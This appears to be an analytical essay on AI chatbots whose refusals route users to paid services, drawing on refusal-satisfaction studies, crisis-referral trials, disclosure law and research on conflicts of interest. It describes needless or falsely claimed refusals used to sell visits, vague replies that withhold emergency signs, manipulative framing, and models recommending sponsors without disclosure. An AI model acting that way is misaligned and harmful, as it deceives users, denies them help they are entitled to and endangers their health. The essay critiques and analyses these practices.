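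People prefer wrong answers to refusals, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 599 people an AI's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They deliberately made half of the answers false. For most participants, the AI also declined two or four of the questions.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers, followed by false answers and then refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated false answers about a point and a half higher than refusals on average. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they preferred false answers to refusals despite having some doubts about their accuracy.

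Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. When the AI declined two questions, a short explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. If a health assistant gives the same explanation each time it declines a skin question, the explanation may soon stop improving users' satisfaction.

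Refusing some questions did not lead participants to consider the AI's other answers more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. The AI that never refused had an average satisfaction score of 3.38, although half of its answers were false. The one that declined two questions and gave reasons scored 3.21.

An operator that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction therefore has a reason to let the chatbot guess, but if it sells medical visits, it also has a reason to make the chatbot refuse. The retailer could satisfy both aims with a refusal that doesn't feel like one, such as a sympathetic reply that leads smoothly into an offer of a video visit.

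### Refusals during conversations about mental health

In these experiments, people see a refusal from a chatbot they have barely used. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by chatbots that people had come to rely on for emotional support in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. They argue that the effect of a refusal depends on what the user expected beforehand and what happens afterwards, as well as on the message.

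One man said that when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, he felt he was losing a friend. Another told a chatbot that one drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice and found the referral infantilising, because he already knew he could see a doctor.

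A woman who made heavy use of chatbots preferred flat refusals to gentler ones. She called replies that changed the subject in a supportive tone "camouflage", and said that with a flat refusal she at least knew what was happening. This is one person's view, but it raises doubt about the popularity of partial compliance, because Zheng and colleagues' participants saw each kind of refusal only once and had little chance to learn to recognise a disguised one.

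Reactions to referrals depended partly on whether people could use the service. The man who felt he was losing a friend lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and he later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. The woman who preferred flat refusals avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared it would track her location or that the police would come to her home. A third user switched to Gemini because of ChatGPT's refusals.

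The professionals generally supported sending people to human help, but one acknowledged that a phone number alone could make someone feel that the AI "is hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, to give them a choice. California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues warn that such laws may encourage standard messages that are easy to defend legally but ignore the person's situation.

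Survey participants rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07, and users gave 3.64. Participants expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones, which suggests that a person's annoyance at the time doesn't fully show whether a refusal helped. The examples came mainly from news stories and Reddit discussions, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the study is more useful for understanding how refusals can go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

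### Whether people use the service

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) measured whether people followed a referral on Koko, an app where people describe stressful situations and get support from other users. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of services such as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline.

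The app also asked roughly half of these users, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The others could select a reason for their reluctance and read a short response to it. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%) and that they didn't want the police called (42.5%). Those worried about the police could read that emergency visits happen in fewer than 1% of cases.

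A few hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that received the extra questions and messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. Only 652 of the 1,580 people answered. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%. The study relied on people's own reports, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko, a for-profit company.

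The extra messages seem to have changed what people did without making them like the app more. About three-quarters of those who answered said Koko's chatbot had done a good job of helping them, with no significant difference between the groups.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch trial, found the opposite pattern. It recruited people who took a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts, and did not expect to contact the helpline. One group read general advice, and the other read a message about their own reason for hesitating, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

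People who saw the tailored message were more satisfied and said they were more likely to contact the helpline in future. But they were no more likely to click through to it at the end (33.1%, compared with 35.7% for the general advice). Some may have made contact later, but the researchers could not check because the service is anonymous. A company that tested only for satisfaction would have adopted the Dutch message and seen no benefit in Koko's.

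The design of the page may matter more than the wording. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, both groups finished with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of those who reached the buttons chose the helpline. The participants were volunteers and more than a third of them dropped out, so the buttons may not explain the difference. If they do, a retailer could steer customers to its own clinic by giving it a booking button and mentioning other clinics in plain text.

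*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) describes a 2007 study of suicidal hotline callers who received a new referral to a mental health service. Two to four weeks later, only 35% had made or kept an appointment. A referral alone was not enough for most of them, which supports the case for the kind of handoff that Amazon's Health AI offers.

There is little other evidence on automated referrals of this kind. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of services that people can use easily and without a formal referral, covered 24 studies, only three of which tested messages sent to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer tool that, like Koko's, responds to people's reasons for avoiding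 crisis services.

These rates are a poor guide to how many customers would buy a $50 video visit. Price is an obstacle to buying the visit, whereas some people avoid crisis lines partly because they fear the police. People with a rash may also be much more willing to see a clinician than people with suicidal thoughts are to call a stranger.

### Handovers, upgrades and abandoned chats

Customer-service departments can count how often a chatbot hands a customer to a human, how many customers buy an upgrade and how many leave before the conversation ends. These counts don't measure whether customers got what they needed. A customer who leaves after a refusal may have found the answer elsewhere or given up. One who buys an upgrade may have already wanted it, or may have believed it was the only way to get an answer.

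The retailer's financial interest also depends on where the chatbot sends the customer. A transfer to the refund desk takes staff time and may cost the retailer the refund, while a transfer to its video clinic earns a fee. The retailer could require three attempts before a customer reaches a person about a refund, yet offer a clinician after one question about a rash. The two routes are worth comparing because they share the same company, customers and perhaps language model. Medical risk could justify some difference in how soon the chatbot transfers customers, but a large difference would need an explanation.

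### Whether people end up better off

Reaching a service is useful only if the service helps. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* describes a study in which callers' distress and suicidal feelings fell during the call. But the study had no control group, so some callers might have felt better without the call.

Spring Health, a mental health platform that employers offer to their staff, contacts users whose screening answers suggest suicidal thoughts and directs them to its own care. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes* (2025) reports that users who had this contact had 30% lower odds of suicidal thoughts returning, even after adjusting for how much treatment they received. They also tended to stay in treatment. The users Spring Health reached may have differed from those it didn't, so the contact may not have caused the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that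 a company can direct people to its own services and leave them better off.

### Why a reply that users like may serve them badly

Suppose a customer tells the retailer's assistant about a spreading rash but doesn't mention that their lips have begun to swell. The assistant could reply that rashes have many causes, that many clear up on their own, and that it helps to keep the skin clean and watch for changes. Or it could say, "I can't help with rashes. If your lips or face are swelling, call 911 now." Judging by Zheng and colleagues' ratings, the customer would probably prefer the first reply, even though the second could save their life.

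Partial compliance works differently here than in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The questions in that experiment could have served a harmful purpose, so a vague answer might protect a third person from fraud or blackmail. In the rash example, only the customer is at risk, and the assistant leaves out the detail the customer needs most.

A vague answer can also stop people from looking further, because a customer who believes that the assistant has answered has no reason to ask anyone else. The user who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, by contrast, knew that ChatGPT had refused. This makes partial compliance a convenient way for an operator to withhold advice, since the customer may be satisfied and may not complain.

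Satisfaction ratings can be misleading after a purchase. A customer who pays $50 for a visit and learns that their rash is harmless may feel relieved and give the retailer five stars. Another customer may correctly learn from a free reply that they can wait, but rate it poorly because they hoped for treatment. If the retailer used these ratings to improve its assistant, the assistant would learn to sell more visits.

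How users feel about a refusal still matters, because people who feel dismissed may ignore good advice or stop asking for help, as some of the professionals in Tang and colleagues' study feared. In the Koko trial, 79.2% of people who used a crisis service said that the chatbot had done a good job, compared with 70.2% of those who didn't use one. The people who used a service may have followed the advice because they liked the chatbot, or liked the chatbot because the service helped them. Operators should therefore try to word refusals kindly, while still making clear that the assistant is refusing and including any safety information the user needs.

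### An experiment on who profits

None of these experiments varied who earned money from the destination. Zheng and colleagues varied the reply but did not include a paid service. The crisis trials measured what people did, but both groups in each trial had the same services to choose from.

A revenue link can affect how users respond to a referral only through what the reply reveals, such as the words "our clinicians", or through how the operator writes and presents the reply. An experiment would need to test both. Changing who receives the payment while keeping the reply identical would not be enough, because users couldn't see the difference.

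Researchers could test the effect of what the reply reveals by recruiting people who visit a health website with a minor, non-urgent question of their own. A nurse would first screen out emergencies, and the assistant would then give each person one of four replies at random. Every reply would list the emergency signs, because withholding them would be unethical.

| | Visit with the operator's own clinicians | Visit with an unconnected clinic |
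|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers the question | Answer, then the offer | Answer, then the offer |
| Assistant declines the question | Refusal, then the offer | Refusal, then the offer |

The price, waiting time and booking button would be the same in all four conditions. Comparing the rows would show how many more visits people book after a refusal, and comparing the columns would show whether they respond differently when they can see that the operator owns the clinic.

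The researchers could test how a profit motive affects the wording of the assistant's replies by asking professional writers to draft them. Half would earn a bonus for each visit booked, and the other half would earn a fixed fee. The researchers would then show each new user a randomly chosen draft. This would capture changes that the four fixed replies exclude, such as a vaguer answer, a more worrying tone or a bigger button. A language model could write further drafts under different system prompts, which would connect this experiment with the tests of models described earlier.

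The researchers would measure satisfaction right after the reply and take bookings and attendance from the clinics' records. Four weeks later, clinicians who didn't know which reply each person had seen would judge whether the people who attended had needed the visit, and whether anyone who stayed at home had an illness that needed care. They would have to contact the people who stayed at home, because a missed illness might otherwise leave no record.

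Harm would be harder to detect than an increase in bookings. Researchers would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bookings from 10% to 15%, and about 2,300 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in missed illness from 1% to 2%. A company that ran a smaller test could easily learn that refusals increase bookings without learning whether they harm users.

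The most worrying result would be that a refusal led to many more paid visits, most of them unnecessary, while satisfaction stayed the same, because the operator couldn't detect the problem from customer ratings. If the extra visits mostly went to people who needed care, the refusal would look much better, but the researchers would still have to check what happened to people who couldn't afford to go. They couldn't offer free visits, because the price is part of what keeps people away. They could instead let people pay as usual and refund them at the end.

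## Disclosure as a remedy

Lawmakers are already regulating paid referrals without evidence from such an experiment, usually by requiring disclosure, which costs little and lets the referrals continue. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) notes that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some include nothing else. For a chatbot, disclosure means telling users that a reply contains an ad, or that the operator profits from the service it recommends.

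### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold the kind of conversation a person might have in confidence with a therapist. It applies only if the company also claims that the chatbot can help with mental health, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The retailer's rash assistant would fall outside the law, as would software that only analyses what people write to match them with a human therapist.

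Under section 13-72a-202, a company may not use such a chatbot to advertise a specific product or service in a conversation unless the chatbot clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product.

The section also bars the company from using users' messages to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. The only exception is that it may use them to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. This limit is stricter than the labelling rule. A company that advertised a sleep app to users because they mentioned insomnia would break the law however clearly it labelled the ad.

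The section ends with a permission. It "does not prohibit" a chatbot from recommending help from a licensed professional, "including a specific licensed professional".

### Whether a chatbot may recommend its own company's therapist

Talkspace's Tee probably counts as a mental health chatbot under this law, because Talkspace offers it to people who want to talk about problems such as anxiety. Suppose a user in Utah describes panic attacks and Tee replies, "A therapist could help with this. Dr. Lee at Talkspace has an opening tomorrow. Sign up today and get $50 off." (The reply is invented.)

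The law doesn't define "advertise". In the ordinary sense, the reply is an ad, since a company is promoting a paid service to a possible buyer. It is also a recommendation to see a specific licensed professional. If the whole reply is an ad, Talkspace has broken the law even if Tee labels it as one, because Tee used the user's description of panic attacks to decide what to offer. If the whole reply is a permitted recommendation, Talkspace doesn't have to disclose that it earns money from Dr. Lee's sessions.

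Talkspace could argue that the permission applies to the whole section, including the labelling rule and the limit on using messages. A practical reason to agree is that a chatbot can't sensibly recommend therapy without using what the user has typed, and a distressed user may get more from a therapist's name and an appointment time than from general advice to seek help. But a therapy company could then promote therapy, its most valuable service, without a label, while still needing one to promote a meditation app.

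The reply is probably best read as both permitted advice and an ad, which a court should separate. The permission covers the advice to see a therapist and the mention of Dr. Lee, but not discounts or subscriptions. The last sentence therefore remains an ad, and Talkspace could not use the panic attacks to decide to show it. Tee's actual practice of directing users to sign up for Talkspace therapy is also hard to fit within the permission, because Talkspace is a company, not a licensed professional.

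Even on this reading, the user might not learn about the financial interest behind the referral to Dr. Lee. The rule on "business affiliation" also fits poorly when the service is the company's own, since a company is not normally affiliated with itself.

Utah can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation of its law on AI mental health chatbots, and a court can make the company give up the money it earned. National Law Review's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a defence for companies that file a written policy with the state, follow it and document how they developed the chatbot.

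### Other rules on chatbots that sell

A 2026 bill in the Kentucky Legislature repeated Utah's labelling rule almost word for word. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) does not list it among the bills that have passed at least one chamber. Most new state laws focus on other problems. Their common themes include protecting minors, responding to crises and telling users they are talking to an AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

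California's SB 1119 went further than disclosure, but only for children. The bill, which the state Senate passed 39 to 0, included measures to stop chatbots from advertising products to children during conversations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill proposed by Representative Seth Magaziner, would cover adults and every subject. It would apply to chatbots with more than 50,000 monthly users. If a commercial arrangement influenced a reply, the operator would have to explain the relationship in plain language, where the user could see it without scrolling. Users could also ask whether any reply they had received was subject to such an arrangement. Someone harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000, whichever was greater.

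The bill would apply to an "omission" as well as a mention, so it might cover an assistant that withheld advice because a partner clinic had paid for referrals. But it defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data or other benefits, and sponsored content as involving a third party. The retailer would have to disclose a $10 commission from an outside clinic, but perhaps not the $50 it charges for a visit with its own clinicians. In property sales, by contrast, US law requires a notice that covers companies the referrer partly owns.

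Older law covers some of these cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. In 2020, it applied the ban to LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. According to the FTC, LendEDU had told visitors that its rankings were objective while selling higher positions to lenders. The company agreed to pay $350,000. A health assistant that presented its list of clinics as impartial but ordered them by commission would run a similar risk.

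The ban on deception can also apply to the refusal itself, which most disclosure rules ignore. If the retailer's assistant had done well in testing, "I can't assess a spreading rash" would be a false statement about the assistant, and it would help sell another service. The FTC would need the test results to prove the statement false.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An unnecessary $50 visit would probably not meet that threshold, but a deceptive reply that kept someone with swollen lips from calling an ambulance might.

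### Advisers who give worse advice after disclosing

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can leave people worse off. All the labelling rules, however, assume that people can protect themselves once they learn who profits.

Cain's dissertation describes the main experiment in detail. The researchers asked 147 students either to estimate the value of the coins in six jars or to advise an estimator. Advisers could examine each jar closely and learned that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group, a note below the advice disclosed this conflict of interest.

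| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators who read the disclosure set their estimates further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the added exaggeration. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50.

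Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned, and they may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect estimators to discount their advice. The estimators' failure to adjust fits another experiment in the dissertation. In it, 112 students saw a number that was 50% too high or too low before they estimated figures such as the US population. Some read a warning that the number came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings made no significant difference.

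Cain acknowledges a weakness in the coin experiment. Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars even when the adviser had no conflict of interest, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate of $18.14 was close to the true average of $18.16, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

The effect on advisers appeared again in a different task. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), 97 advisers helped strangers estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, and earned more if the estimate was too high. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average when the conflict of interest stayed hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it.

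A language model isn't known to feel guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but the people who write its instructions might feel freer to promote the retailer's clinic once every offer carries a label. They might also make the offer more forceful to overcome the label. Researchers could test the model's own response by giving it the same sales instruction with and without a note that the customer will see a disclosure.

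### People who follow advice they distrust

Sah and colleagues studied the people receiving the advice. In their first experiment, 120 pairs of strangers met at a research truck in Pittsburgh. In each pair, an adviser gave advice to a chooser, who picked one of two dice to roll for small prizes. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. In most pairs, the adviser could win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this incentive to the chooser in writing, and the chooser then picked a die in front of them.

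The share of choosers who took the worse die rose from 42% without disclosure to 76% with it. Among those advised to take die B, disclosure lowered trust in the advice, but they also treated the warning partly as a request for a favour. They wanted more strongly to help the adviser and felt more uncomfortable saying no.

The table gives the share who chose the worse die in this and later experiments.

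| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in front of the adviser | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knew about a prize that the chooser didn't | 55% | 82% |
| Choice in private | 12% | 42% |
| Choice in front of the adviser, then a private chance to change it | 21% | 41% |

In the last experiment, 71% of choosers who received a disclosure initially took the worse die. Many changed their minds after the adviser left, so privacy reduced the pressure but did not remove it.

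Choosers were also less likely to take the worse die when the warning came from someone other than the adviser. The rate was 53% when the researchers disclosed the conflict in the chooser's instructions, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it. In a later version, the rate was lowest (43%) when choosers learned that the adviser didn't know about the warning.

The social pressure in the rash example is probably weaker than these results suggest. The customer is alone with a screen, and few people would feel rude for declining a retailer's video visit. The results apply better to a companion app or a chatbot such as Tee, where users may have confided in the character making the offer. An operator could reduce the pressure by placing the notice outside the conversation, in the app's own text.

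Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could increase readers' trust in a blogger's expertise and make the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A customer who skims "our licensed clinicians" may take the phrase as a sign of quality and overlook the operator's financial interest.

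### When disclosure helps

Advisers in these experiments could not avoid the conflict, but in a second dot-counting experiment Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose how they were paid. An adviser could earn $5 if the estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Of the advisers whose choice would stay secret, 63% took the payment that created a conflict, compared with 33% of those who had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%, and the average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8.

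A third experiment added voluntary disclosure. Advisers accepted the conflict 39% of the time without disclosure, 23% when they could choose whether to disclose and 16% when they had to. Those who chose not to disclose knew that the other person would learn of that choice. Voluntary disclosure might have little effect on a chatbot whose users don't know that there is anything to disclose.

These results are a stronger argument for disclosure rules than the idea that customers will correct for bias. The retailer can avoid its conflict of interest, so having to disclose the $50 fee might lead it to change the arrangement. But the advisers gave up only a few dollars, and many said they did so for ethical reasons. Customers already know that businesses sell things, and a company with a profitable clinic has more to lose than the advisers did.

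Earlier research cited by Sah and colleagues suggests that disclosure also works better when biased advisers face penalties or deal repeatedly with the same person. Cain and Banker (2020) are more sceptical. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. In medicine, the adviser may be sincere, and the patient has no such clear sign of deception.

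### Labels in chatbot replies

A label doesn't help users who don't notice it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied refusals about mental health. Many of the 179 participants failed to recognise personalised ads inside chatbot replies, and some preferred replies with undisclosed ads. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that a substantial share of readers missed a sponsored recommendation even when it carried a disclosure.

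In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% considered ads in chatbot replies unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. The sample was small, and disliking ads in principle doesn't help people spot them.

The operator should also add the label with ordinary software instead of relying on the model, since models in Wu and colleagues' tests often didn't mention the sponsorship.

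Even a label that everyone noticed could fail to improve decisions. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 users are ill, a needless visit costs $50 and a missed illness costs $4,950. A referrer that sends everyone to its clinic causes $49,500 in needless visits. Suppose a label makes 30% of users, ill and well alike, distrust the advice and stay at home. Needless visits then cost $34,650 and three missed illnesses cost $14,850, so the total is still $49,500.

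The total would be the same for any percentage, because the illness rate in this example equals the 1% threshold at which a visit is worthwhile. General distrust would do harm in a sicker group and help in a healthier one. Disclosing that the operator earns money from the visit gives customers no information about their rash, but asking about warning signs separated the people who needed a visit from those who didn't, which cut the total to $14,500.

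### Alternatives to disclosure

Four other remedies rely less on the customer's ability to correct for bias.

| Remedy | Effect on needless refusals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an unpaid option | Makes each refusal less profitable | The operator can make the option hard to use |
| Cooling-off step | Little, unless many customers cancel | Delay can be dangerous |
| Separating the referral decision from revenue | Removes a direct influence on each refusal | The company still sets the rules |
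| Outside audit | Can reveal refusals that a sales instruction caused | Auditors need access to internal records |

The easiest of these measures is to name an option the operator doesn't profit from. Sah and Loewenstein note that people rarely seek second opinions, partly because of the cost and partly to avoid insulting their adviser. A chatbot can remove both obstacles by adding "your own doctor or a free nurse line can also help" to the same message. The link to the nurse line should be as prominent as the link to the clinic.

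A cooling-off step gives customers time to reconsider without the seller present. It suits subscriptions, such as the retailer's monthly health plan, because a day's delay rarely matters, but having to wait for a medical visit could do serious harm. For visits, the retailer could instead let customers book immediately and cancel for a full refund until the visit begins. This option wouldn't help a customer who never learns that the visit is unnecessary.

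The retailer could separate the referral decision from revenue by splitting its assistant into two parts. The first would read the customer's message, ask about warning signs and decide whether to answer or refer. It would have no information about the clinic's prices or free appointments, because such promotions could influence its decision. Drug advertisements changed models' recommendations even without an instruction to favour the drug. The second part would then list places to go. The retailer would also have to stop paying booking bonuses to the staff who write the rules.

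In the referral formula, this sets the margin to zero when the assistant makes each decision, so the threshold stays at 1%. The company could still choose an overcautious threshold in advance because it owns the clinic. Sah and colleagues think the best solution is to remove the conflict wherever possible, which here would mean selling the clinic or giving up the fee. Customers would then lose any convenience the connection provided.

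Outside auditors could check whether any of these measures works by posing as customers, as Gottschalk and colleagues' patient did with the Swiss dentists, without the retailer's permission. They could learn how often the assistant refuses, but would need the system prompt to learn why. The federal bill would require operators to keep an internal registry of third-party deals that influence replies. This would give auditors a place to start, though the registry might leave out the operator's own clinic.

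An operator can also change its prompt within minutes, for instance just before an inspection. Auditors would therefore need a dated copy of every version and of the model it ran on.

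## When a referral becomes steering

Auditors who obtained every version of a retailer's prompt would still have to decide which replies to object to. A retailer may send customers to its own clinic, and some of them will need to go, but it may not steer them. A reply is steering only if revenue influenced it and a different reply would have served the user better.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* uses the word differently. It tells models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which can be political as well as commercial. US mortgage law is closer to the meaning here. The Federal Reserve wrote a rule against steering by loan originators, including mortgage brokers. As reproduced by LegalFix, the rule says a broker may not direct a borrower to a loan "based on the fact that" it pays the broker more, unless the loan "is in the consumer's interest". A broker who happens to earn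 more from the better loan has therefore not broken the rule.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) classifies influence by how it acts on a person's decision. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative. Manipulation is hidden influence, where people don't realise that someone is shaping their choice, or misunderstand how. Manipulators can use deception, which means causing a false belief, but they can also use true statements, for example by drawing attention to an unimportant fact so that people give it too much weight.

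The retailer could sell a video visit by any of these means except coercion, since the customer can close the page. It would be using persuasion if the assistant listed the emergency signs, explained what a clinician could add and gave the price. Writing "I can't assess a spreading rash" would be deception if the assistant had assessed such rashes well in testing. The assistant could also manipulate the customer without saying anything false, by mentioning a rare and frightening complication just before the offer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add in a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), that online manipulation works by targeting people's vulnerabilities. A customer who has just typed out their symptoms has told the retailer a good deal about their vulnerabilities.

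Whether a reply is steering depends on whose interest it serves, not on the method the operator uses. An assistant that wrote "We don't answer skin questions because we would rather sell you a visit" would still be steering users, even though it deceived nobody, because it would be withholding the signs of an emergency for money.

Manipulation can also happen without steering. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees they shouldn't drink that evening. Their friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that this person will see them. The plan works and the person makes a better decision, but Susser and colleagues still call it manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing. A chatbot that exaggerated the danger of a rash to get someone to a free clinic would also be manipulating them, even though no revenue would be involved.

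Another of their examples closely resembles a profitable safety refusal. People who see a health warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. Suppose the public learned that the alcohol lobby had paid the officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The warnings would still be true, but Susser and colleagues think people would rightly feel manipulated. A customer who reads a safety refusal similarly assumes that the company is worried about safety.

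Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) points out that most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are obvious to the target. Some accounts define manipulation as trickery, and others as pressure short of coercion. The dispute matters most for companion apps, where a character may openly pressure the user by saying it will be lonely unless they subscribe. A retailer's refusal usually works because the customer doesn't see the motive, so it would count as manipulation under most of these accounts.

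### The argument against paid referral after a refusal

The case against these replies can be set out in four premises.

1. The user relies on the reply to judge what is unsafe and where to go.
2. The operator gains if the user goes there.
3. The gain makes a needless refusal or a worse destination more likely.
4. The user cannot easily tell when this has happened.

The conclusion is that the reply wrongs the user unless the operator has put safeguards in place.

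That conclusion also assumes that people can wrong those who rely on them by exposing them to a hidden risk they could easily have reduced. A driver who knows the brakes are bad wrongs the passengers even if everyone gets home safely. This assumption goes further than Thompson's view that a conflict of interest is not in itself wrongdoing, but it resembles the legal profession's practice of censuring lawyers who take on a client without dealing with a conflict. Someone who thinks that only actual harm can wrong a person would conclude that only the users misled by the reply are wronged.

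Each premise is open to challenge. Users know that companies sell things, so they may not rely on a retailer's assistant when it praises the shop's own skin cream. A safety refusal is harder to discount, because it looks as if the company is turning business away. A customer who distrusts the refusal also still doesn't know whether their rash is dangerous. In Cain and colleagues' coin experiment, people who knew their adviser was biased still discounted the advice too little.

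The second premise is usually true, but it may be harmless. The paid service could be the best one available, in which case the operator gains because the user does. A same-day visit may well be worth $50 to someone who would otherwise wait weeks for their own doctor. That is a good reason to offer the visit, but it doesn't justify withholding the emergency signs. The clinic can also be the best option only for users who need a visit, and in the earlier example, 990 of the 1,000 users were well and didn't need one.

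A retailer's reputation suffers only from the errors that people discover, which limits one reply that defenders of the operator could make to the third premise. They could say that reputation aligns the operator's interests with the user's, because a retailer that sold needless visits would lose customers once they found out. Rasch and Waibel's study of garages gives this some support, since the incentive to overcharge was stronger where garages cared little about their reputation. However, a missed emergency can end in a lawsuit and a news story, while a needless visit usually ends with a relieved customer. The fear of bad publicity therefore adds to the incentive the fee already gives a retailer to refer too many people.

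The evidence for this premise is uneven. Doctors ordered more scans after acquiring a scanner in two of three comparisons. Most language models recommended a sponsor's expensive flight, but all ten models in the homework test tried to solve the problem themselves. Money can evidently lead to worse referrals, but the claim that it leads to needless refusals rests more on the operator's incentive to order them, and on how easily it could do so, than on any measurement.

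The best objection to the fourth premise is that users can check whether a refusal was needed by pasting the same question into another chatbot. This is free and takes seconds, which was never true of getting a second opinion from a doctor. But users need a reason to check, and a refusal that mentions safety doesn't give them one. The second chatbot may be overcautious too, as OpenAI's models were in the triage tests, so a second refusal is weak evidence that the first was justified. If the second chatbot does answer, the user has to work out whether it is more capable or just more reckless. Even so, this premise is the most likely of the four to weaken, because needless refusals would be much easier to notice if people routinely asked two assistants.

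An operator can avoid the conclusion by weakening one of the premises. Naming an unpaid option weakens the second premise, and letting in outside auditors weakens the fourth. The argument therefore still allows paid referral, but the operator has to show what it has done about the risk.

### Five tests

The argument applies to a whole class of replies. Judging one reply, or one system prompt, takes more specific questions.

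| Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Would the reply be the same if the referral earned nothing? | The system prompt and its history, or a trial without the revenue link |
| Could the chatbot safely have answered more? | Results comparing the assistant with clinicians |
| Are free or better options named? | The reply, and the prices and waiting times nearby |
| Does the urgency match the case? | The conversation and a clinician's opinion of it |
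| Does the safety reason still hold after payment? | The same request from a free account and a paid one |

A reply is steering if revenue changed it and it does badly on at least one of the other tests. An outsider can often judge the urgency and the options from the conversation alone, but will find it much harder to establish whether revenue influenced the reply.

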